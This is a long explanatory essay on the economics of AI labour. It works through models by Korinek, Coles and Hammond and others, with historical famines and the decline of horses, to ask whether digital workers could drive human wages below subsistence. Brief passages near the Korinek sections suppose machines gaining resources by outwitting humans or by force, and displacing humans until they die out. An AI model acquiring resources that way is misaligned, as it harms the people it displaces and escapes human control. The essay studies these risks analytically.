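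Hanson and Restrepo disagree mainly about diminishing returns. In Restrepo's long run, each extra chip adds as much output as the last, so a chip's work keeps its value however many chips there are. In Hanson's model, each extra machine adds less output than the last, and the value of the machines' work falls along with their price. If land or energy is scarce, Hanson's assumption is better.

The computing power that replaces a worker may be worth much more than it costs to produce. While chips are in short supply, their owners can charge as much as the chips would earn in their most valuable other use. Human wages would fall to around $2 a day only after chip production had caught up with demand.

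### Comparative advantage

A common reply is that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something. This means they give up less of other goods to make it than a digital worker would, even if the digital worker is better at everything.

Suppose a human can produce 4 meals or 4 reports a day, and a digital worker with a robot body can produce 40 meals or 400 reports. To produce a meal, the human gives up 1 report and the digital worker gives up 10, so both gain if they trade at 5 reports per meal. The human, who has to eat 3 meals a day, produces 4 and sells one for 5 reports instead of the 1 report they could have written in that time. The digital worker gives up 5 reports for a meal instead of 10.

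But growing food takes land. Suppose the human needs a whole plot to grow those 4 meals, and the digital worker could get 40 from it. If the digital worker costs the equivalent of 1 meal a day to run, its owner can offer up to 39 meals a day in rent, while the human can offer only 1. The owner outbids the human for the plot, and the human goes hungry despite still having a comparative advantage in growing food.

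If digital workers were few, they would stick to reports, since 400 reports buy 80 meals at that price, and this would protect the human. But the owner can run another copy for 1 meal a day and send it to the field, and this stays profitable until there are no plots left. Restrepo points out that the theory never required both sides to specialise, and that a big enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price.

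Barnett accepts that humans would still gain from trade and might always find some kind of work. But he objects that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy enough calories.

### When the customer wants a human

Some buyers want a person to do the work, and better machines can't directly change that. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay for. Computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades, but people still watch humans play. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs" that society might reserve for humans, such as priest, judge and lawmaker.

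Demand like this could support wages substantially. In one of Hanson's examples, labour's share of output drops from 25% to 5% and then stays there because people keep buying services that only humans can provide. Wages fall to a fifth of their old level relative to output per person. But the economy doubles every 27 months, so wages would return to their starting level within about six years and keep rising. Rents and human wages would both be constant shares of output, so wages would also keep up with the price of land, which general technical progress does not guarantee.

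It is unclear how large the share would be or whether it would last. Restrepo doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist over a tireless team of artificial experts who knew them perfectly, or deny a sick child better treatment because it lacked the human touch. Korinek and Suh add that human judges may become hard to defend if machines are demonstrably fairer, and that a robot priest could pass as human by making a few deliberate mistakes.

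Human workers would also need customers with money. Digital minds that kept their own earnings might not want human waiters or singers, in which case demand would have to come from humans with income from property. A musician could live well by playing for human landowners, but only while humans still owned land.

### Bottlenecks and leftovers

Another hope is that humans will keep some essential task that limits the rest of the economy. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if continued economic growth requires either ever more of it or a limitless rise in its price. Producing energy and transporting goods are plausible examples. If humans alone could do such work, their wages would rise sharply, but so would the reward for automating it. In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though humans may still do some of it too.

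Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. Restrepo's examples include hospitality, crafts and design. Fortune (2026) reported it as partly good news that most human work may never be important enough to automate, but that work may pay little. Suppose that replacing a hotel receptionist takes computing power that could earn $80 a day elsewhere. If displaced workers from other industries apply for the job and push the wage down to $30 a day, the hotel will keep hiring people because automation would cost more.

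Humans may keep physical work for longer. Hanson guessed in 1994 that janitors would be safe for longer than programmers. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds essential physical tasks to Restrepo's framework. Moravec's paradox is the observation that walking and handling objects, which people find easy, are hard for machines. If computing power eventually stops growing, humans can keep these tasks because they are too expensive to automate. If it grows without limit, humans are sure to keep only the tasks that no amount of computing power could automate. Many tasks are expensive to automate, but it is hard to think of an essential one that no machine could ever do.

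According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), whether wages fall or rise depends more on how easily someone can measure the result of the work than on how much skill it takes. Pay for easily measured work falls towards the cost of computing, while pay for work in messy, unpredictable settings rises with the economy. The paper calls the premium for work in those settings "precarious", because a new way of measuring the result could eliminate it.

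### Can technology outrun scarcity?

Technology has outpaced scarcity since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett thinks it could continue to do so for many years after AI can do every job. The world's capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year. If digital workers made up nearly all of the labour force and both they and capital grew at that rate, technology in the equation above would have to improve by a factor of only 4.6<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 17% a year, to hold wages steady. If capital did not grow at all, technology would have to improve by 84% a year. Over the long run, output per hour in American businesses has grown by roughly 2% a year, and part of that came from extra capital.

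A large digital workforce would also do research. In Korinek and Suh's model, when machines automate innovation, output and wages grow faster and faster and become infinite within a finite time. Korinek and Suh do not take this result literally, and expect fixed factors to eventually slow both production and research. Caplan, writing at Econlib, expects ordinary obstacles such as zoning to hold back a digital economy long before that. These obstacles would slow both research and the growth of the digital workforce, so they could either raise or lower wages.

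Barnett argues that wages would eventually fall because technology must stop improving at some point. Productivity growth of only 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even growth of 30% a year would take more than 1,100 years to produce the same increase. So the argument is convincing about the very long run but is little help in predicting wages this century.

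His odds that wages fall below subsistence, one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125, are therefore mostly judgement. He allows for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer humans, and a period in which people do not trust AI to manage things. He calls the 2045 figure "somewhat low". The case for a fall by 2045 depends on digital workers multiplying faster than factories, power plants and new ideas, which could happen but does not follow from the equation.

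### How far has substitution come?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), it put the best model at about one hour and found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has been faster since then, and the best models now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

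These are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and a 50% success rate would be too low for most jobs. The threshold in Korinek and Suh's model depends on the share of all tasks in the economy, including lifting patients and fixing roofs, that machines can do, and nobody has measured that share.

Firms may also be slow to adopt technology that already works. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision estimating that humans would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But that study dates from 2024 and covers only visual tasks, and such evidence can become outdated.

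Labour's share of income in the United States has been shrinking since about 2000, well before AI could do much paid work. Total pay can still rise when labour's share falls. If income grows 4% while the share slips from 51% to 50%, total pay rises by about 2%. Profits and rents can grow for many reasons other than AI, so the falling share does not show that AI is responsible.

Average wages can also hide falling pay. In one version of Korinek and Suh's model, a shrinking group of workers earns more and more while machines push down everyone else's pay, so the average could look healthy for some time.

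Rising wages would be little reassurance, because Hanson's model and Korinek and Suh's both predict that wages rise before they fall. How much warning workers get may depend on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that if the limit is computing power, pay adjusts gradually as chips become plentiful. If the limit is what AI can do, a worker's pay can hold up until AI can do the last task that only that worker could do, and then drop suddenly.

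## Can a working market let people starve?

In the standard theory of competitive markets, nobody starves, because economists assumed at the outset that everyone could survive without trading. People trade only when it leaves them no worse off, so they also survive when they trade.

In *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Arrow and Debreu (1954) gave the first general proof that a competitive economy can have an equilibrium, a set of prices at which every market clears. They assumed that each person could live off what they already had and still have some of every good left to sell. They called this assumption "clearly unrealistic", but the proof needed some guarantee that everyone had something of value to sell. Later proofs assume less. In *Irreducibility, Resource Relatedness and Survival in Equilibrium with Individual Non-convexities*, Hammond (1991) assumes only that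 people are free not to trade, and notes that they might not survive without trading.

Arrow and Debreu thought that an equilibrium was impossible unless everyone had some asset or skill that others would pay for. Vilks (2022) gives a counterexample with three goods, in which markets clear but people who have only their labour to sell end up with nothing. Technical progress could produce such a case by making labour almost worthless.

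The economist Tjalling Koopmans pointed out in 1957 that the theory left out the problem of survival. He suggested a "hard-boiled" alternative, in which anyone with too few resources to live starves immediately, and proposed looking for an equilibrium in which only some people survive. Hardly anyone took up the idea until Coles and Hammond worked it out in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* (1993).

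### Plenty of food, and a quarter of the people starve

Coles and Hammond imagine a country of farmers who differ only in how much land they own. Each unit of the crop takes λ units of labour and τ units of land, and extra labour is useless without extra land. Each person can supply up to ℓ units of labour and needs c units of the crop to live. Competition leaves farms with no profit, so the value of a unit of crop equals the wages and rent that go into it. Measuring the wage w and the rent r in units of crop,

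$$1 = \lambda w + \tau r$$

Suppose λ, τ and c are all 1, and ℓ is 2. The country has 100 people and 150 units of land. Fifty people own 3 units each, and the other fifty own none.

1. The land can produce 150 units of crop, one and a half times what everyone needs.
2. Growing it takes 150 units of labour, but 100 living people would offer 200.
3. If the wage is above 0.5, every landless person can afford to live and wants to work. There is too much labour, so the wage falls.
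4. If the wage is below 0.5, no landless person can earn enough to live. The landowners can supply only 100 units of labour between them, so farms run short and bid the wage up.
5. The wage therefore settles at 0.5, where 2 units of labour buy exactly 1 unit of food. The rent is also 0.5.
6. At 2 units of labour each, the harvest employs 75 people. The landowners fill 50 of those places, which leaves 25 for the landless. The other 25 landless people have no income and starve.

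Each landowner gets 1 unit of food from wages and 1.5 from rent, so the 50 landowners eat 125 units of the harvest and the 25 surviving labourers eat the remaining 25.

The landless are all identical, so nothing in the model determines which of them get the jobs. Coles and Hammond therefore use a slightly looser definition of equilibrium, in which people exactly on the margin of survival may either survive or starve.

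People who own some land can still starve. Suppose instead that 80 people own 1.8 units of land each and 20 people own 0.3 each. The larger owners can supply 160 units of labour, more than the harvest needs, and can live off their land whatever the wage. So the wage falls to zero and the rent rises to 1. The smaller owners then receive 0.3 units of food each, and all 20 starve.

### An efficient famine

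An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. The famine in the example is efficient in this sense because land limits the harvest. Keeping one more labourer alive would not produce more food, so the unit of food they ate would have to come from somebody else.

Coles and Hammond prove that this result holds beyond the example. In a large population whose needs vary enough from person to person, an equilibrium in the ordinary sense exists, even though some people may not survive it. Any such equilibrium is Pareto efficient. The starvation can occur without any monopoly, tax or misleading price, so it is not a market failure as economists use the term. But Pareto efficiency is a weak standard, since giving a dictator everything the dictator wants also meets it.

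Leaving the market to trade among themselves would not help the starving either, because they have 50 units of labour and no land to use it on. People in Restrepo's AI-free zone would face the same difficulty if they had to rent their land from outside.

Coles and Hammond also give a condition under which everyone survives. Roughly, every group must be able to offer the others something they value while keeping enough for itself to live on. The landless in the example do not meet this condition because their extra labour adds nothing to the harvest.

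The country could still feed everyone. If each person received 1.5 units of land, each could grow 1.5 units of food with their own labour. More generally, a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome, including one where everyone lives, if the government first makes suitable lump-sum transfers, which are payments that do not depend on what people do.

A tax on rent also works. Suppose the government takes two thirds of all rent and pays everyone an equal subsidy worth 1 unit of food. Everyone now lives and offers to work, which pushes the wage down to zero and the rent up to 1. Each of the 50 landowners keeps 1 unit of rent after tax and receives the subsidy, for a total of 2. That is half a unit less than they would have without the tax, and it saves 25 lives. The landless live entirely on the subsidy. Buying the food and handing it out in equal shares would have the same effect.

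Subsidising food does not help the landless. Suppose the crop used to sell for $1, and the government now pays half the price of food out of a tax on rent. The price farmers receive rises to $2, but buyers still pay $1. Rent rises from 50 cents to $1.50, and the tax takes $1 of it, leaving landowners with the same 50 cents as before. If food did become cheaper for buyers, more of the landless could survive and look for work, and competition for jobs would push wages down until they could buy no more food than before. This result depends on the fixed proportions of land and labour. If farms could grow more by hiring more people per hectare, the taxes might change how many they hired.

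Private charity could also feed the 25, but Coles and Hammond expect donors to give too little, because each would prefer to leave the giving to others. Their model is also static, whereas real malnutrition kills slowly, often through disease. It does not cover how survival today affects later population size.

### Adding digital workers

Coles and Hammond's model does not include machines. The following extension is not theirs, but it keeps their assumptions and the numbers from the first example.

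Suppose a digital worker supplies 2 units of labour, as a human does, but needs only 0.1 units of crop, or the equivalent in electricity from the same land. Digital workers own nothing, and firms add more of them whenever the wage is above 0.05, so the wage falls to 0.05 and the rent rises to 0.95. A landless human who works as much as possible now earns 0.1 units of food, a tenth of what they need, so all 50 landless humans starve.

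| | Wage | Rent | Food per landowner | Landless survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 25 of 50 |
| Humans only, with the rent tax and subsidy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 50 of 50 |
| With digital workers, no subsidy | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.95 | 0 of 50 |

The landowners still supply 100 units of labour, so only 25 digital workers find work, and they use only 2.5 units of the harvest in total. Most of the food that used to keep 25 labourers alive now goes to the landowners. The landless can therefore starve without a huge digital population consuming the country's resources, as long as firms would add more digital workers if the wage rose.

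Digital workers also put people with small plots in more danger. When all workers were human, anyone who owned any land could survive on their wages and rent. Now a person needs about 0.95 units of land to survive, which is almost enough to feed them without any wage.

This outcome is efficient too. Replacing a digital worker with a landless human would free 0.1 units of food but use 1, so someone would have to give up the other 0.9. Although the equilibria before and after digital workers arrive are both efficient, the move from one to the other does not benefit everyone, because 25 labourers who would have lived now die.

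There is still enough food for everyone. If digital workers did all the work, 75 of them would use 7.5 units, leaving 142.5 units for 100 humans who need 100. A tax of about 70% on rent would pay for everyone's food. In this example humans own all the land, so the famine comes from how humans divide the harvest among themselves. Famine would be harder to prevent if digital minds or their descendants owned the land as well.

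### What a person can command

The economist Amartya Sen had reached a similar view of starvation by studying actual famines. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he argues that people starve because they cannot get hold of enough food, and that a food shortage is only one possible cause.

Each person starts with an endowment, such as their labour, land or savings. Their entitlement is the range of things they could legally obtain with it, whether by growing food, selling goods, working for a wage or claiming state benefits. If no option in that range includes enough food, they starve unless someone gives them food or they steal it. This can happen because they lose part of their endowment, as when a farmer loses land, or because what they have buys less than before. For example, a barber can starve if the price of haircuts falls too far relative to the price of rice, even if the harvest has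 not failed.

Two equally poor people can therefore face very different risks. A sharecropper, who works someone else's land for part of the crop, takes home food. A labourer paid in cash has to buy food at that week's price. A peasant with enough land has what Sen calls "trade-independent security", which the standard theory takes for granted. A factory worker doesn't have it, and neither does the factory's owner, unless the owner keeps a large store of food.

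Sen thinks the danger of famine is greatest when many people already depend on wages but do not yet have social security. Large numbers of people in rich countries are out of work for long periods, and he credits social security, more than high average incomes, with preventing famine there. If digital workers made human labour nearly worthless, far more people would depend on social security.

Famines can also happen during a boom. If one group grows richer and buys more food, the price rises for everyone, and a group whose income has not kept up may starve even if the harvest is as large as before. Sen's main example is Bengal in 1943. Of the kinds of famine he describes, this one is closest to the Malthusian worry about digital minds.

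### Bengal, 1943

Wholesale rice in Calcutta cost 13 to 14 rupees per maund (37 kilograms) in December 1942 and 37 rupees in August 1943. Around the town of Bolpur, the daily pay of unskilled farm workers rose by about a third between December 1941 and May 1943, while the price of rice rose more than fivefold, so a day's pay bought a quarter as much rice. The price of a haircut bought less than a fifth as much. Peasants and sharecroppers who grew rice were less exposed to the price rise, because they had their own food or received a share of the crop.

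The official Famine Inquiry Commission put the number of deaths at about 1.5 million. W. R. Aykroyd, the Commission member mainly responsible for the estimate, later thought it too low. Sen finds that the Commission's own method leads to about three million. Osmani, in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, gives two to three million. Many of the victims died of cholera, malaria and smallpox after the worst of the hunger had passed.

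The cause is also in dispute. The Commission blamed a serious shortage of rice. A cyclone and a fungal disease had damaged the main crop of 1942, which was 17% below the average of the previous four years, and the Japanese occupation of Burma had cut off imports. But according to Sen, the total supply of rice for 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. After allowing for wheat imports and population growth, he found that there was still about 9% more grain per person than in 1941.

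1941 was an unusually poor year, so comparing 1943 with it makes 1943 look better. The Commission also thought that Bengal had entered 1943 with less rice in store, though one of its members objected that nobody had data on stocks. The economist Mohiuddin Alamgir argued that annual totals hide severe shortages in particular districts and months. Sen replied that food left those districts because buyers in places like Calcutta could pay more for it, which is what his theory would predict. More recently, the historian Mark Tauger has argued that the fungal disease destroyed much more of the crop than the official figures show.

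If the critics are right, Bengal is a weaker example of starvation amid sufficient food. Differences in people's means of getting food would still help explain why labourers, fishermen and craftsmen suffered more than rice growers.

Bengal was also far from a free market. The critique *Professor Sen's explanations examined* quotes a passage in which Sen says that military construction had driven up demand and that the state paid for much of it by printing money. Officials removed boats from a large part of the river delta to keep them from a possible Japanese invasion, which disrupted fishing and transport. For the same reason, they bought about 40,000 tons of rice from coastal districts. The government and employers also supplied food to more than a million workers in and around Calcutta, along with their families. The state had put the war effort first, which did not require anyone to want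 villagers to die, and its purchases helped drive up the prices villagers faced.

The state also enforced property rights throughout. Sen describes people dying in front of well-stocked food shops that the state protected. The law did not entitle them to the food, and they had nothing to exchange for it.

### Ireland and the Highlands

A blight destroyed much of Ireland's potato crop from 1845, and about a million people died over the following years. Ships kept carrying grain and livestock to England. The historian Cecil Woodham-Smith, whom Sen quotes, wrote of "huge quantities of food" leaving the country while its people starved.

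This can happen in a working market. Exporters sell to people who can pay, and the blight had destroyed poor families' income along with their food. Sen notes that Adam Smith's defence of the grain trade concerned how well it meets demand, which includes only the needs people can pay to meet. Officials often missed this distinction between need and demand. During the 1865–66 famine in Orissa, in eastern India, a British commissioner was disappointed that traders had not brought in more grain, because he thought the urgent demand should have attracted it.

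The exports do not prove that Ireland had enough food. The exported grain could not have replaced all the lost potatoes, and by 1847 Ireland's grain imports, mostly cheap maize, were several times its exports. Stopping exports in the first winters would have helped, but people without money would still have needed someone to give them the food.

Policy shaped the Irish famine too. The British government refused to ban exports, and from 1847 it denied public relief to anyone holding more than a quarter of an acre, so many families had to give up their land to eat. Coles and Hammond quote Woodham-Smith's view that conquest, confiscation and punitive laws had produced the system of landholding behind the misery. A model that starts with half the people landless leaves out this history.

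The Highland Clearances are a closer parallel for people losing their land to a more profitable use. From about 1750 to 1850, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of tenant families, often to make way for sheep. Sheep farmers could offer several times the existing tenants' rent, because mills in the south wanted wool and a few shepherds could look after a flock that covered a whole valley. The tenants' work was no less productive than before, but the land could earn more without them.

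Most of the tenants did not starve. Many moved to small plots on the coast, where they fished or gathered seaweed for industry, and others went to the Scottish Lowlands or emigrated. They still had somewhere to go and could find paid work. People who lost their land to data centres or solar farms might have neither option if digital workers had also taken the jobs elsewhere.

The Clearances, too, had causes besides rent. Many landlords and their agents considered Highland society backward and set out to remake it, and some burned houses to stop people from returning. Many tenants believed that clan membership gave them a right to live on the clan's land, but the courts recognised only the landlord's title, and constables and sometimes soldiers enforced the evictions. Sheep farmers could outbid the tenants only because the law treated the land as the landlord's to let.

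## When does the human population shrink to nothing?

Coles and Hammond's model covers a single harvest. Distinguishing a temporary famine from extinction also requires a rule for how one year's income affects the next year's population. Korinek's 2018 model of humans and machines has such a rule. "Machines" here means digital minds that can do any work a human can.

### One set of rules for both populations

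Economists normally count a family's spending on food as consumption and a firm's spending on a machine as investment. Korinek treats the two alike, since both keep a worker going and may pay for additional workers. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business at the University of Virginia. Each population supplies labour, absorbs part of the economy's output, and grows or shrinks according to how much it absorbs:

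$$L_i' = G_i(x_i)\,L_i, \qquad i = h \text{ (humans) or } m \text{ (machines)}$$

L is the size of the population now, L′ is its size in the next period, and x is the amount each member absorbs. The growth factor G rises with x. The subsistence cost s is the amount at which G equals 1, so the population stays the same size.

In slides titled *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) used the American national accounts for 2018 to estimate how spending is currently split between the two populations. Household consumption made up 68% of spending, investment 18%, and government, which serves both, 17%. (The total exceeds 100% because imports exceeded exports.) The estimate is rough because investment includes houses, and because firms record much of their spending on computing as a running cost, which these figures exclude.

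With a fixed amount of land, only some combinations of humans and machines can last. Output has to cover everyone's subsistence cost exactly:

$$s_h L_h + s_m L_m = Y$$

Korinek's "dynamic Malthusian frontier" is the set of lasting combinations in which neither population could be larger without the other being smaller.

### Who owns the land

Suppose output is

$$Y = T^{1/3}(L_h + L_m)^{2/3}$$

with land T equal to 1. Humans and machines are equally productive, but a human needs 1 unit of output to live and a machine needs 0.1. One unit of population could stand for a billion people.

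1. **Humans alone.** Output covers subsistence when L<sup>2/3</sup> = L, so humans number 1.
2. **Humans own the land.** Machines multiply until their wage falls to 0.1, which happens when there are 296 workers of both kinds. Output is then 44.4, and a third of it, 14.8, is rent. The rent and the humans' own wages support 16.5 humans, alongside 280 machines.
3. **Machines own the land.** They spend the rent on more machines until output only just covers their upkeep, which happens at 1,000 machines. The wage is then 0.067. A human needs 1, so humans die out.

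The technology is identical in the last two cases. Between them lie all the cases in which humans own part of the land.

| Human share of the land | Humans | Machines | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 280 | 0.100 |
| 50% | 12.7 | 574 | 0.080 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 903 | 0.069 |
| 3% | 1.1 | 970 | 0.067 |
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 0.067 |

If humans owned just 3% of the land, there would be slightly more of them than before the machines arrived, because total rent would have grown a hundredfold. But nobody could live on wages alone in any row of the table. Even where humans own everything, a person without a share of the rent earns a tenth of what they need.

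Korinek offers two readings of the case in which humans own all the land. Humans may own the machines too, or the machines may be "emancipated but broke", free to keep their wages but earning only enough to keep running. Humans are equally well off either way, so their welfare depends on who receives the rent.

The case in which machines own everything also answers the common objection that an economy would collapse without human customers, because the 1,000 machines buy everything they produce.

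Machines that own the land can displace landless humans even if they need more to survive. Suppose a human needs 1 unit and a machine needs 1.2. Machines multiply until output only just covers their upkeep, at which point the wage is 0.8. Machines can live on that wage because they also receive rent, but a human with no land cannot. In this example, landless humans survive only if a machine needs at least one and a half times as much as a human.

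If humans own the land, machines are worth keeping only when they need less than two thirds of a unit, which is what one more worker adds to output when the human population is 1. A machine that needed more would use more than it produced, leaving less for humans. Korinek (2018) calls the two situations competition and symbiosis in a later set of slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*. He also points out that machines could gain resources outside the market, by outwitting humans or by force. A computer virus, for example, already uses computing power without owning anything.

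### Three exceptions

Korinek then lets machine productivity grow indefinitely. A human can earn no more than it costs to run the machines that would do the same work, so the human wage falls towards zero. His proposition is that the human population also falls to zero, unless one of three conditions holds:

1. Humans keep all the rents, because machines have no property rights.
2. Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into the goods humans consume.
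3. Human labour is essential for making something that machines cannot do without.

The effect of making machines ten times as productive in the example depends heavily on the first condition. If humans own all the land, the human population rises from 16.5 to about 1,500. If machines own it, the human wage falls from 0.067 to 0.0067.

The first condition is stricter than the example requires. If humans kept a fixed 3% of the land, the same tenfold improvement would raise their number from about 1 to about 100. The slides give no proof of the proposition, but it presumably assumes that machines that can own property would gradually acquire the humans' land.

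The third condition is that human labour always earns some share of output. Even if that share were only 1%, a smaller human population would mean more for each person, and the decline would stop. This condition holds today because humans still build and repair the chip factories and power stations that digital minds depend on, but it fails once machines can do that work too.

Lo and Zhao reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, some AI activity helps the human population grow and some harms it, and the effect is larger when there are many AI systems per human. Failures occasionally hit a whole lineage of AI systems at once. If only humans can restore the systems afterwards, AI cannot drive the human population to zero, because with fewer humans the systems recover less well from each failure, so their numbers fall and they do less harm. The human population is still not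 guaranteed to recover, and could stay low or rise and fall indefinitely.

The protection goes away if AI systems can restore themselves and would outgrow humans without any help. Humans then survive in the long run only if the share of AI activity that benefits them exceeds

$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{\beta_- - \gamma_H/\Lambda_\infty}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}$$

Here β<sub>+</sub> and β<sub>−</sub> measure how strongly helpful and harmful activity affect human growth, γ<sub>H</sub> is the rate at which humans would grow on their own, and Λ<sub>∞</sub> is the greatest influence AI can have. Suppose help and harm are equally strong, and humans' own growth can offset a fifth of the worst possible harm. At least 40% of AI activity must then benefit humans to keep their population from falling to zero. At 35%, the population would fall to zero even though AI was still doing a great deal of good and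 nobody intended any harm. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the 40% is only an illustration.

### Do digital minds need the same things as humans?

Korinek's second condition would protect humans if machines ran on resources people have no use for. Present-day AI runs on resources people also use, though so far it has mostly affected the prices of goods whose supply can be increased through investment.

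Memory chips are the clearest case. AI data centres compete for them with the makers of phones and computers, and the resulting shortage has pushed up phone and computer prices. Customers who can afford only a cheap phone are likely to be priced out first, as the poorest would be in a competition for food. But manufacturers can make more memory by building more factories, whereas the supply of land is fixed, and people can live without a new phone.

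Electricity is harder to go without. In PJM, the power market that serves all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C., the price of keeping power stations available rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. Demand from data centres was a major reason. This charge is only one part of a household's electricity bill. More power stations would lower the price, provided there were sites and fuel for them.

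A data centre seems to use little water for the amount of work it does. If the New Carlisle data centre ran at its full 1.1 gigawatts and used one to two litres of water per kilowatt-hour, it would use as much water in a year as it takes to grow food for roughly 9,000 to 18,000 people. By Epoch AI's median conversion, its chips could do the work of about 10 million people. Its water use can still cause serious local problems where water is already scarce. *Farming for data* (Eriksen, 2026) lists water rights among the questions that data centres raise for farmers on the High Plains, a dry region where many rely on irrigation.

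Land is the closest thing to Korinek's fixed factor, and some of it now sells for prices that no farmer could match by growing crops. A Wisconsin family sold 173 acres near a data centre for $10.2 million, or $59,000 an acre, about 17 times the assessed value of $3,400 an acre, according to Space Daily's *A Wisconsin family sold 173 acres at Port Washington* (2026). *Ninety-six landowners in Salem Township, Pennsylvania sold about 1,700 acres* (2026) reports that a developer paid them $586 million, or roughly $345,000 an acre.

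The amount of land is still tiny. *Data Centers Aren't the Only Threat to Farmland* (Gibbons 2026), a commentary critical of the industry, puts the loss at tens of thousands of acres. The United States has about 880 million acres of farmland, so even 50,000 acres would be less than 0.01% of it. Developers are also paying for features such as a nearby power line, which most fields lack. Prices like these would threaten the food supply only if they spread to ordinary cropland, for example because solar farms needed it.

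For now, the sellers are human and the sales make them rich, as in the case where humans own the land. Some owners refuse to sell. *Pennsylvania Farmer Turns Down Nearly $16 Million Offer From Data Center Developers* (Roepel, 2026) describes one of several farmers who chose to keep their land, a choice a tenant farmer would not have had.

Pueyo cites biofuels as a precedent for machines competing with people for food. Roughly a third of the American maize crop is now made into ethanol, mostly for cars. Pueyo cites work on the role of biofuels in recent famines, and warns that a small income may buy very little when food prices reflect what other users can pay. How much biofuels raised food prices is disputed, but demand for fuel can make food more expensive without anyone intending to cause hunger.

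Land may not be the main constraint for a long time. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect that once AI can do all essential tasks, computing hardware and robots will be the slowest-growing essential input, and their owners' share of income will rise towards 100%. Investment can expand the supply of both, so human wages need not fall as they do when land is fixed. But ownership matters just as much in their model, because a country's residents lose the same income whether it goes to foreign investors or to AI systems that control their own earnings.

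### Would expanding into space help?

The Sun gives off about three billion times as much energy as the Earth absorbs, a difference of only 32 doublings. If energy use grew by 3% a year, going from all the sunlight the Earth absorbs to all the Sun's output would take about 740 years. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the world's AI computing capacity, it would take 23 years. Nobody could build that much hardware in 23 years, so the speed of construction would probably limit growth. Bostrom argues that even a civilisation expanding beyond the Sun at the speed of light could not keep up with exponential growth.

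Space could help people on Earth well before then, if digital minds found it cheaper to run there and stopped bidding for land. Panels in orbit can get nearly constant sunlight, and the heat from computers in space does not warm the Earth. But someone has to launch the equipment, cool it without air or water, and repair it.

Farmland would be protected only if electricity cost very little more in orbit than on the ground. A hectare of solar farm produces about 876,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Suppose the deserts and roofs are already full of solar panels, and electricity costs 1 cent more per kilowatt-hour in orbit. A firm would then pay up to $8,760 a year for a hectare of land, while typical American cropland rents for about $400 today. At that price, the 0.06 hectares needed to feed one person on grain would cost $526 a year, almost half the income of someone at the World Bank's $3-a-day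 poverty line. The land for an ordinary diet would cost about $1,750 a year, more than that person's entire income.

If orbit became cheaper than land for digital minds, the pressure on farmland would ease for as long as there was room to expand. Humans would still need a claim to the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This is less than a two-billionth of the Sun's output, so leaving it alone would cost a solar-system-wide economy almost nothing. But in a market, rich buyers could also easily afford to buy it.

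### What happened to horses

Korinek's 2019 slides include the example of horses, which lived and worked alongside humans for centuries until engines took over their work. Korinek quotes the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1983 that human labour would lose its importance in production in the same way.

For a long time, new machines created more work for horses. Railways wiped out long-distance coaches. Between Liverpool and Manchester, 29 coaches ran each day in early 1830, and only one by 1833. But horses still had to carry passengers and goods to and from the stations. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay comparing horses with human workers, the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

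Engines that could replace horses at nearly everything reversed this. England had 3.25 million working horses at the peak in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The blog post *Machines Replacing Humans* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark's explanation that there was always a wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but that wage "did not pay for their feed".

The decline in horses and mules on American farms was slower at first and then steeper. Csorba's (1959) report for the US Department of Agriculture, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, gives the figures.

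| Period | Fall in number |
|---|---|
| 1920–1940 | 44% |
| 1940–1950 | 46% |
| 1950–1958 | 57% |

Over the whole period, the number of horses and mules fell by 87%, from almost 26 million to under 3.4 million. Many of the remaining animals had little to do. In 1956, about two thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year.

Slaughter accounts for only part of the decline. Of the animals that disappeared from farms, 6% went to federally inspected slaughterhouses in 1940, and between 40% and 50% did for most of the 1950s. Many farmers kept old horses they were fond of and did not replace them, so much of the decline came from fewer births.

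None of Korinek's exceptions protected horses. Horses owned nothing, people had other uses for the land that fed them, and farms could manage without their work. Even so, their population did not reach zero, and the United States has more than six million horses today, mostly for riding, racing and companionship. Their survival depends on humans who like having them and can afford to keep them.

The horse is better evidence for falling wages than for rising land prices. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because oil-burning tractors were replacing the horses that ate it. Cheaper feed slowed the decline in horses but didn't stop it. Readers commenting on the essay suggest that stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not get cheaper in the same way. Roads built for cars also made horses less useful. A human whose job is mostly talking to colleagues might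 likewise become less useful if nearly all those colleagues were AI systems.

The main difference between horses and people is that people can own land and shares, vote, and go to court. People also have children who will never repay the expense, whereas a farmer breeds a working horse if it is likely to earn more than it costs. A firm decides whether to run another copy of a digital mind in the same way as the farmer.

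### The fertility objection

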